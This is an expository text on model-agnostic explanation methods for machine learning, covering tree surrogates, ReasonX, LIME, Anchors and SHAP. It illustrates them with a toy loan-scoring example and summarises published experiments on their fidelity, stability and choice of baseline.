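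A heart-disease tree is easier to follow. Its first split classifies a patient as healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold, including a normal exercise test, no chest pain brought on by exercise, and being female. Another of the conditions is high fasting blood sugar, which a doctor would expect to suggest disease. An explanation should reveal surprises like this. The oddity could come from the network itself or only from the tree. Changing some patients' blood sugar, while keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the network's answers change would help to tell which.

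More complex models often need larger trees. On the word-stress task, fidelity kept rising as the tree grew, so the user had to choose between a readable tree and a faithful one. On the promoter task, extra splits barely improved fidelity. The networks gave weight to many of the 57 features, and Craven suspects that trees are poorly suited to describing such models.

### Asking questions of a tree

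*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a program, ReasonX, that answers questions about a decision tree so that users don't have to read all of it. The tree may be the model itself or a surrogate for another model. ReasonX turns each path through the tree into a set of linear inequalities, adds any conditions the user states and finds the cases that satisfy them all.

The loan rule fits this format because "at least 2 of 3" is the same as a ≥ d + m. Someone who specifies only a steady income (a = 1) would learn that the lender grants the loan unless the applicant has both high debt and a missed payment. The refused applicant could add that the missed payment can't be changed (m = 1). The only solution is then d = 0, so getting out of high debt would have changed the decision.

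The reasoning is exact for the tree, but it applies to the black box only where the two agree. State and colleagues tested three-level trees as global surrogates on five data sets about income and credit, and fidelity ranged from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent. At the lowest fidelity, the tree disagreed with the black box on nearly one applicant in four. Using five levels instead of three on the income data raised fidelity from 92.1 to 94.8 per cent. It also lengthened the average rule from about three conditions to four and increased the number of routes to a different decision from about 4 per person to 14.

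ReasonX can check an answer about what would change a decision by sampling 10,000 cases that fit the answer and running the black box on them. It samples uniformly and ignores correlations between features, so the check can rely on applicants who could not exist.

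## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

A global surrogate such as TREPAN's tree has to approximate a model across all inputs, so it may be wrong about the case someone asks about. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which builds a new, much smaller surrogate for each prediction. LIME runs the black box on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula only has to work near that input, so the copies closest to the original get more weight. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?* that more than 21,000 papers had cited the method by January 2025.

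### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME begins with a version of the input that a person can read. Many text models turn each word into a long list of numbers that means nothing to a reader. LIME instead describes a text by which of its words are present, and an image by which of its patches (connected areas of similar pixels) are visible. It writes this description as a row with a one for each word or patch that is present and a zero for each that is missing, so the original input is all ones.

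The method then has four steps:

1. Switch off some parts at random. Copies of the sentence "I hate this movie" include "I hate movie" and "I movie". In an image, the hidden patches turn grey.
2. Convert each altered copy z back into the form the black box uses, and record the output f(z), usually the probability of one class.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original input x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
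4. Fit a simple model g to the recorded outputs, using these weights.

The fourth step solves this problem:

explanation = argmin L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

"Argmin" means choosing the g that makes the total as small as possible. L measures how badly g copies the black box near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, in which each part that is present adds a fixed amount to the prediction. Writing z′ for the ones and zeros that describe a copy, the error is

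L = sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

"Why Should I Trust You?" sets Ω to zero if g uses at most K parts and to infinity if it uses more, which puts a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

Finding the best K words exactly would take far too long, because a text with 200 different words contains more than 22 quadrillion sets of ten. LIME therefore uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, and a strong enough penalty makes every weight zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until K features have non-zero weights and discards the rest. It then refits the weights of those K features by weighted least squares, without the penalty. The user sees a short list of words or image patches, each with a weight that counts for or against the prediction.

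LIME's running time depends mostly on how long the black box takes to make a prediction. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two built-in limits. First, the readable version of the input may leave out what the model relies on. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no set of visible patches can explain why. Second, a linear formula may fit the model poorly even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

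### The refused applicant

The applicant refused by the toy lender has a steady income, high debt and a missed payment, so all three features are coded as 1. Switching features off produces the eight rows of the loan table. With three features, LIME can keep them all and skip K-Lasso.

A fit that gives all eight rows equal weight is

score ≈ 65 + 20a − 20d − 20m

It puts the effect of high debt at −20 and predicts a score of 45 for the applicant, whose true score is 40. A fit to only the applicant and the three rows that differ in one feature is

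score ≈ 80 + 20a − 30d − 30m

This formula gives debt an effect of −30 and is exact on those four rows. It is less accurate further away. For someone with a steady income and neither problem, it predicts 100 instead of 80.

LIME's distance weights give answers between these two. Suppose D² counts the changed features, and let w = exp(−1/σ²) be the weight of a row with one change, where the applicant's own row has a weight of 1. Rows with two and three changes then have weights of w² and w³, and least squares gives

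effect of debt = −10 − 20 / (1 + w)

| Width σ | Weight w after one change | Effect of debt | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | −20 | 45 |
| 1.20 | 0.5 | −23.3 | 42.2 |
| 0.66 | 0.1 | −28.2 | 40.2 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | −30 | 40 |

The answers differ because a linear formula cannot represent the lender's extra 20-point deduction. The fit spreads the deduction across the separate terms for debt and the missed payment, and the weights determine how. Each answer is correct for its own neighbourhood. An applicant who wants to know what paying off the debt would have done needs the −30, but the person running LIME cannot tell from the data that they should choose a narrow width.

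The neighbourhood's width can even determine whether a feature appears in the explanation. Suppose LIME explains the decision, coded as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. When all samples have equal weight, a steady income has a coefficient of 0.5. In the narrowest neighbourhood its coefficient is zero, because the model would refuse this applicant with or without a steady income.

### A classifier that relied on email headers

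Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. But when they used LIME on one of its predictions, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group. The test messages had the same kind of headers, so the accuracy score could not reveal the problem. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

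Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to see how the classifier would do outside the newsgroups. Its accuracy there was 57.3 per cent, not much better than guessing. They then trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. That version scored lower on the newsgroup messages (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 per cent), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

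Users can check an explanation like this by querying the model once more. *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, describes a similar classifier that gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME assigned 0.14 of that to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", another header word. Removing both words should lower the probability to 0.31, and the classifier's new probability was close to that.

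### Simulated tests

To test whether LIME finds the features a model really uses, Ribeiro and colleagues needed models whose workings they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions (linear models with few features) and decision trees to judge whether reviews of books and DVDs were positive. No prediction used more than ten words. They then counted how many of those words appeared in ten-word explanations. Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the figures:

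| Explainer | Books, logistic regression | Books, decision tree | DVDs, logistic regression | DVDs, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.1% | 97.0% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Parzen | 72.8% | 78.9% | 60.8% | 80.6% |
| Greedy | 64.3% | 37.0% | 63.4% | 47.6% |
| Random words | 17.4% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

The Parzen method fits one smooth approximation to the whole model and takes its slope at the input. The greedy method removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did badly on trees because removing one word often doesn't change a tree's output. LIME's results are impressive, but the test only checked whether it found the right words, not whether it weighted them correctly. The models were also far simpler than the ones people most need help understanding.

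A second test covered more complex models. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user tried to identify the trustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. The score was F1, which combines the share of trustworthy predictions that the user accepted with the share of accepted predictions that were trustworthy. Across four kinds of model and both sets of reviews, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100, Parzen scored between 81.7 and 94.3, and the greedy method scored at most 58.1.

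The last simulation added ten meaningless features that were linked to the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. It compared pairs of random forests that had almost the same validation accuracy, but one was at least 5 percentage points more accurate on the test data. The simulated user had to pick the better forest by counting predictions that depended on the meaningless features. The user picked correctly more often with LIME than with the greedy method, especially when the submodular pick procedure chose which explanations to show.

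Submodular pick selects a few local explanations to help people understand a whole model. It scores each feature by its weight across all the explanations, then repeatedly picks the case whose explanation adds the greatest total importance from features not yet covered. This avoids showing someone many explanations based on the same features, and the chosen set has at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

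### Tests with people

The next experiments used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who were not machine-learning experts. The workers compared explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers for six messages, with six words in each explanation, and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. Each condition had 100 people. With LIME and submodular pick, 89 per cent chose correctly, compared with 68 per cent with greedy explanations of randomly chosen messages.

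Other workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw ten messages with explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people worked on the first round, five new people on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 final classifiers. Each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work in total. Although the workers never saw the web pages, average accuracy on those pages rose from 57 to 74 per cent, compared with 69 per cent after the researchers' own clean-up.

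In the most famous experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent judges decided whether each student had identified snow as something the classifier might be using.

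| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may simply have noticed the snow on a second look. The flaw was also unusually easy to see in a picture. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can help people find an obvious shortcut, but it provides little evidence about subtler ones.

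### The case for a separate explainer

Ribeiro and colleagues argue most fully for separating explanation from prediction in their companion paper on model-agnostic interpretability. They thought the usual alternative, using only models that people can read directly, gave up too much accuracy on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, where the vocabulary is huge and a word like "not" can reverse the meaning. With a separate explainer, engineers can choose whatever model works best.

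People using a separate explainer can also choose an explanation that suits the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. The explanation doesn't have to use the model's own features, so LIME can explain a model in terms of words even if the model works with lists of numbers.

The other two advantages appear when an organisation changes models. Users who have learned to read one kind of explanation can keep using it with the new model. Engineers can also compare the old and new models in the same format, as the Mechanical Turk workers did. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with the sentence "This is not bad," which they gave to a logistic regression that considered words separately and a neural network that processed the sentence as a whole. LIME explained both models' judgements with the same kind of bar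 chart.

They conceded several difficulties:

- Local explanations may seem to contradict one another, because a complex model can use the same feature differently in different cases.
- It was unclear how to choose a representative set of explanations for images or tables, where submodular pick doesn't work as easily as it does for text.
- Some legal or ethical settings may require an exact explanation, which an approximation cannot provide.
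- People can delete a bad feature after seeing an explanation, but it is hard to feed more detailed corrections back into a model whose internals are off limits.
- A simple model with a few well-chosen features is sometimes just as accurate, and is then the better choice.

Ribeiro later added the need for extra queries. The last item on the list matters most, because most of the argument for separation depends on complex models being more accurate.

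### Different runs, different explanations

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this noise because of the distance weights, but later tests suggested it was less robust.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to tell benign from malignant breast tumours and ran LIME 100 times on one prediction. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the input and listed five of the 30 features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

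They also tried a neural network that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which made 600 features. To compare the five-feature lists from two runs, they divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists with two features in common score 2/8, or 0.25. The average was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two runs typically agreed on only one or two of the five features, and a doctor could reasonably conclude that such a list was useless.

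Their remedy is to keep adding copies until the list settles. The lasso adds features one by one, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the formula has not yet explained. S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up with a new set of copies. If not, it calculates how many more it needs:

new number = old number × (required test value / observed test value)²

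If the test requires a value of 1.645 and the observed value is 0.8, LIME needs about 4.2 times as many copies. With up to 100,000 copies, the sepsis scores rose to 1.0 and 0.78.

More copies mean more queries, and *BayLIME* (2020) points out that limiting queries is the most effective way to speed LIME up, though it makes the explanations less consistent. A consistent explanation can still be wrong. In the loan example, using all eight rows with equal weights gives −20 for debt every time, even though debt lowered this applicant's score by 30 points. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit a network like the sepsis model.

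### Choosing the neighbourhood

Making more copies does not determine which width to use. Gaudel et al. (2022) used the tabular version of LIME to explain a model of wine data in *s-LIME*, which presents a different method from Zhou's. The software's default width was 0.75, with no reason given. Raising it to 100 reordered the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every weight zero.

A small width keeps the explanation local, but in the loan example a width of 0.1 would give each row with one change less than a billionth of a billionth of the applicant's own weight, leaving almost no data for the fit. The software also uses a small penalty that pulls the simple model's weights towards zero, and with so little data the penalty outweighs the evidence from the rows. *GLIME* (2023) found a related problem with images, where small widths made the explanations unstable because most copies had tiny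 weights. Ribeiro and colleagues expected weighting the copies to protect against noise, but it can therefore make the noise worse.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived what the default version for tables computes. Some of their results are reassuring. As the number of copies grows, the explanation converges to a fixed answer. If the black box is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the true ones, and features that the black box never uses get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

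Other results show how loosely the software defines "near". It splits each numerical feature into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the data, and checks only whether a copy is in the same range as the original. Two people in the same ranges for every feature therefore get the same explanation, apart from noise, while someone whose income is a penny over a boundary can get a completely different one.

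The software also picks the ranges for each copy at random, so a typical copy differs from the original in three-quarters of its features. The default width grows with the number of features, and such a copy still gets more than half the weight of an identical one. The explanation is then much less local than the name suggests. For a very large width and p ranges per feature, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula becomes

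weight = p / (p − 1) × (average output in the case's range − average output overall)

In the loan example, high debt has two possible values. The average score is 45 with high debt and 55 overall, so the formula gives 2 × (45 − 55) = −20, the same as the fit with equal weights.

At some widths, the weight of a feature that matters can cancel out to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found the same in an earlier, simplified analysis. LIME can also make the opposite mistake and give weight to features that don't matter. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a model that uses one pair of features when a switch feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. Only one pair matters for any single case, but LIME can still give credit to the other because some of its copies fall on the other side of the switch. This happens even when the features are independent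 and the calculation is exact.

*Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to choose the width. A model whose output changes sharply between nearby inputs needs a narrow width, but someone who already knew where those changes occur would have less need for LIME. A sensible precaution is to try several widths and distrust any feature whose weight changes sign or disappears. The next major method, SHAP, fits the same kind of weighted formula but takes its weights from a rule for sharing credit.

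### Anchors: rules with clear limits

A LIME explanation doesn't show how far from the original input it applies. When LIME explained the neural network's prediction for "This is not bad", it gave both "not" and "bad" a positive weight, because together they made the sentence positive. A reader might then expect "not" to have a positive weight in "This is not good" too.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced the weights with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. For the example, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive sentiment. If either word is missing, the rule makes no prediction. Two measures describe a rule:

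- precision = share of altered inputs meeting the conditions that get the same prediction as the original
- coverage = share of all altered inputs that meet the conditions

The program looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95 per cent. It starts with no conditions and adds one at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. Estimating a rule's precision requires querying the model, so the program uses most of its queries on rules that are hard to tell apart.

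For the refused applicant, an empty rule has a precision of 50 per cent because the lender refuses half the rows. "High debt" raises that to 75 per cent, and so does "missed payment". Together they reach 100 per cent, with a coverage of two rows in eight. The anchor is "refuse anyone with high debt and a missed payment". Unlike a linear formula, it shows that the two problems matter in combination. It also shows that a steady income would not help.

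Anchors can also show that a model is unfair. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor for the prediction "re-arrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five earlier offences and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

A study of 26 students with some training in machine learning tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. The students saw predictions from models of income and re-arrest, and from a system that answered questions about two pictures. They then guessed the model's output for new cases or chose "I don't know". The table shows the results after one explanation. Precision is the share of guesses that were right.

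| | Income | Re-arrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, no explanation | 54.8% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Precision, LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
| Precision, anchor | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% |
| Cases guessed, LIME | 89.2% | 55.4% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| Cases guessed, anchor | 43.1% | 24.6% | 31.9% | 27.3% |

People were much more reliable with anchors and faster on all four tasks, but they guessed far less often. Multiplying the figures and averaging over the tasks shows that people were right on about 49 per cent of all cases and wrong on 18 per cent with LIME, compared with 31 per cent and about 1 per cent with anchors. Anchors are clearly better when a wrong guess does serious harm, and LIME may be better when any guess is more useful than none. A second explanation narrowed the difference on the income task, where precision was 89.9 per cent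 with LIME and 87.4 per cent with anchors.

Anchors work poorly for borderline cases. One man in the income data had a 57 per cent predicted chance of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his details reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, age, race and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative for such cases. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same case, though this should be rare. Like TREPAN, both LIME and anchors may query the model about unrealistic cases, such as a photo of a beagle with another picture laid over most of it.

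The choice also depends on who needs the explanation. Ribeiro argues that a borrower would get more from LIME, because its weights suggest which changes might improve the chance of a loan. He argues that an anchor for the refusal would be more useful to the system's designer. The anchor shows the refused applicant that high debt and a missed payment were enough for a refusal, but not whether fixing just one of them would have secured the loan.

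## SHAP: sharing out one prediction among the inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) appeared a year after LIME. It uses weights that follow from a theorem about dividing a joint payoff, so the user doesn't have to choose a neighbourhood width. Its attributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline (the input, or set of inputs, used for comparison).

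### Dividing a joint payoff

Cooperative game theory studies players who earn something together. A function v gives the worth of every possible group of players, and the problem is how to divide what the full group earns. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one division meets four conditions, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list as follows:

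- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined winnings is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

For n players, the share of player i, called the Shapley value, is

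φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The final bracket is the amount player i adds by joining group S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! orders in which the players could join one at a time where exactly the members of S join before i. Player i's Shapley value is therefore the average amount i adds across all these orders.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes three men who together win $1 for each point of the highest score among them. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5. The second man adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives later, which averages $2 over all orders of arrival. The first man adds $5 or $1, which averages $3, and the third adds nothing. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people recruited online to divide the credit in this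 story, and 30 others to do the same in a similar story about two symptoms. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. But both stories are puzzles about fair shares, so the result is weak evidence that SHAP helps people understand a complicated model.

### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. They were trying to fix a fault in earlier explainers that worked on any model, which hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either value is 1, hiding either value alone changes nothing because the other still makes the expression true. Those explainers would wrongly give both values zero importance.

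Looking at every subset avoids the mistake. With both values hidden, the expression is true in three of the four possible cases, so the expected result is 3/4. Revealing either value first raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each value comes first in half the orders, so each gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8. Adding both shares to the starting 3/4 gives the actual result, 1.

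In SHAP, the worth of a subset of features is the model's average output when those features keep their values and the others vary. In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained the model without the features outside the subset. This required the original training data and a new model for every subset, so the method could not treat the finished model as a black box.

Their 2010 version estimates a feature's Shapley value by repeated sampling. For each sample, it puts the features in a random order and picks another case at random. For every feature that comes before the feature of interest in that order, it replaces the other case's value with the explained case's value. It then runs the model on the result twice, once with the explained case's value for the feature of interest and once with the other case's value, and records the difference between the predictions. The average of these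 differences converges on the Shapley value. In the worst case, the method needs about 65,000 samples per feature to be 99 per cent sure of an error below 0.01 in a predicted probability, though a thousand or so usually gave a reasonably small error. Most explanations took under a minute on a 2009 laptop, but one model took more than an hour on medical data with 279 features.

The explanations could reveal differences between models that gave the same answer. For example, a decision tree and a random forest both classified an animal as a bird, but the tree relied only on the animal's feathers, while the forest also used its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair. When a model had learned patterns from purely random data, the explanation showed those patterns.

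Lundberg and Lee's contribution was partly to organise the field. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form, a starting value plus a fixed amount for each feature that is present. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within that form:

- Local accuracy: the amounts add up to the model's output for the explained case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets zero.
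- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its share does not fall.

LIME with hand-picked weights must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency. In the loan example, LIME's widest fit violated local accuracy by predicting 45 for an applicant whose score was 40.

### KernelSHAP step by step

The theorem also shows how to repair LIME. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any type of model, keeps LIME's regression and replaces its weights. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out the procedure in more detail than the original paper, with Lundberg's help:

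1. Choose a subset of the features to keep at the explained case's values.
2. Fill in the other features from the baseline. If the baseline is one case, copy its values. If it is a set of background cases, make one filled-in input from each.
3. Query the model on these inputs and average the outputs. The average is the worth of the subset.
4. After repeating this for many subsets, fit a linear formula to the results by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the attributions.

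A subset that keeps s of the n features has the weight

weight = (n − 1) / (number of subsets of size s × s × (n − s))

The empty and full subsets would have infinite weight, since s or n − s is zero. In practice the program forces the formula to match the model's outputs for both subsets exactly, which is why the attributions always sum to the difference between those two outputs.

For the toy lender, take as the baseline an applicant with none of the three features, whose score is 60. The six subsets between empty and full all have a weight of 1/3, and the fitted formula is

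score ≈ 60 + 20a − 20d − 20m

It is exact for the baseline, the refused applicant and two of the other six subsets, and 10 points too low for the remaining four. LIME's fit with equal weights found the same three coefficients, but its formula started from 65 because the fit did not have to match the baseline and the refused applicant exactly.

A model with n features has 2ⁿ subsets of features. Thirty features give more than a billion subsets, so with 100 background cases, explaining one prediction would take more than 100 billion queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method that works in every case. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features.

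KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets, drawing those with larger weights more often. This works because the weights are uneven. With thirty features, a subset that keeps one feature has about 40 million times the weight of a subset that keeps fifteen. Of the more than a billion possible subsets, the 60 that keep one feature, or all but one, have about a quarter of the total weight. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than the earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy.

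### Compared with whom?

The formula can be checked by hand for the loan. A steady income adds 20 points wherever it comes in the order. High debt takes off 10 points if it comes before the missed payment and 30 if it comes after, because the extra 20-point deduction applies only once both problems are present. Each case occurs in half the orders, so debt's average contribution is −20 points, and so is the missed payment's.

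A different baseline gives different attributions for the same applicant and the same score:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Steady income | High debt | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the features | 60 | +20 | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| Applicant with a steady income only | 80 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| Average of all eight kinds of applicant | 55 | +10 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 40 |

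All three rows are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored 20 points less than someone with no income, no debt and a clean record. The second explains why the applicant scored 40 points less than someone with the same steady income and neither problem. Income gets zero there because it is the same for both applicants, not because the lender ignores it. In the third row, debt lowers the score by less because half the applicants in the average also have high debt.

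The second comparison is probably the most useful for a refused borrower, since it leaves out what the borrower shares with a successful applicant. The usual practice is to compare with an average over background data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue more generally that we can't say how far a feature is responsible for an output until someone specifies what the input should have been instead.

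The attributions also don't predict what a change would do. Debt gets −20 in the first two rows, but either paying it off or undoing the missed payment would raise this applicant's score by 30, from 40 to 70. Doing both would raise it by only 40, because the extra deduction can only be removed once. SHAP splits that deduction between the two features so that the total comes out right, so neither share equals the effect of fixing one problem. LIME's narrowest fit gave −30 for each, which matches the effect of fixing either problem alone but overstates the effect of fixing both.

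In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that an attribution can be read as a causal effect in the world outside the model only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers seldom state and which seldom hold. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

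### What should replace a missing feature?

Choosing which background cases to average over is harder when features are correlated. Suppose an explainer keeps an applicant's high debt and has to fill in the payment record. It can draw the record from all applicants or only from those with high debt. Researchers call the first approach interventional or marginal, and the second observational or conditional. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

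Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then assumed independent features to make it easier to compute. Aas and colleagues set out to improve on that approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that the definition was wrong and the approximation was correct.

The lender's four-row record, in which high debt and missed payments always occur together, shows what is at stake. Imagine a second lender that ignores missed payments and uses

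score = 60 + 20a − 40d

The two lenders give identical scores to everyone in the record. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 50, and the refused applicant's attributions are:

| Lender and method | Steady income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lender, filling in independently | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Second lender, filling in independently | +10 | −20 | 0 |
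| Either lender, filling in to match known features | +10 | −10 | −10 |

SHAP values distinguish the lenders under independent filling but not under conditional filling. Conditional filling attributes part of the second lender's refusal to a missed payment, which that lender's formula never uses. This happens because a missed payment is a sure sign of high debt in this record, so learning of either one lowers the expected score equally.

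Janzing and colleagues use an even simpler case, a model that returns its first feature and ignores a second that always equals the first. Conditional filling gives the ignored feature half the credit. They argue that an explainer should distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A person's debt and missed payments may influence each other, but changing the debt entry does not change the payment entry, and an explanation of the model concerns the entries. The explainer should therefore draw the unknown entries from their usual distribution, regardless of the values of the known ones.

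The argument for conditional filling starts with the worth of a subset of features, which Aas and colleagues take to be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only those features. If guesses are judged by squared error, the best one is the conditional average, and a guess that ignores what debt reveals about missed payments is worse. Independent filling also queries the model on unrealistic inputs. Separating the two lenders required inputs with high debt and no missed payment, and no applicant in the record fits that description. A model's training data may have included nothing similar, and its output for such inputs may be little more than an accident of training. The explanation then depends partly on model behaviour that no real applicant will encounter.

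Neither side's experiments settle the question, because each used a measure that favoured its own approach. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took the right attribution to be the feature's coefficient times the distance of the feature's value from its average. Independent filling came closer to this, but the formula they used as the standard is the one independent filling gives for a linear model. Aas and colleagues scored their method by how well it approximated the conditional values, which favours the conditional approach in the same way.

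The purpose of the explanation is the better guide. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends independent filling for loan applicants and conditional filling for finding causes in biology. It also shows how credit for an unused feature can be informative. Its example is a linear model, trained on survey data from 25,535 people, that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Conditional filling still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. If the omitted feature were race or sex, such credit could alert an auditor that other features were standing in for it.

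That makes a non-zero value ambiguous. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a feature that never changes the prediction is guaranteed zero credit under independent filling, but not under conditional filling. An auditor who finds credit for sex in a conditional explanation therefore cannot conclude that the model uses sex. Zero credit for sex under independent filling doesn't show that the model ignores information about sex either, because a proxy such as occupation may carry the same information and receive the credit instead.

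Conditional filling is also difficult in practice because it requires estimating how the missing features are distributed for each combination of known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this as its disadvantage and says the debate over when to use each version continues. A third approach, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), uses knowledge of which features cause which. If high debt leads to missed payments, debt gets credit for its direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through the payments. This approach suits someone who wants to know how a change in the world would affect the prediction, but the user has to supply the causal knowledge because the model's inputs and outputs don't contain it.

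### Different runs, different reasons

Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique answer only after someone assigns a value to every subset of inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that Shapley values therefore have a family of definitions, depending on the choice of background data. Software often draws this data at random, so the definition can change slightly each time the program runs.

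In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They tested five kinds of model on four data sets, three about income or credit and one about diabetes. For each case they kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times with different samples of 100 background cases, a size common in the software's own tutorials. In one example, a neural network confidently predicted a bad outcome for a loan applicant. The three leading features in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run they were savings, the status of the current account and credit history. An applicant who received only one of these lists would have no way of knowing that the other existed.

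The disagreement was widespread and persisted for predictions that the models made with high confidence. Three of the data sets had ten features or fewer, so KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 subsets was enough to cover every possible subset, which leaves the background sample as the source of the variation there. Hwang and colleagues also found that the usual measure, the overall distance between two sets of attributions, could be small even when the order of the top features changed. Changes in order are more worrying because most users read the rankings.

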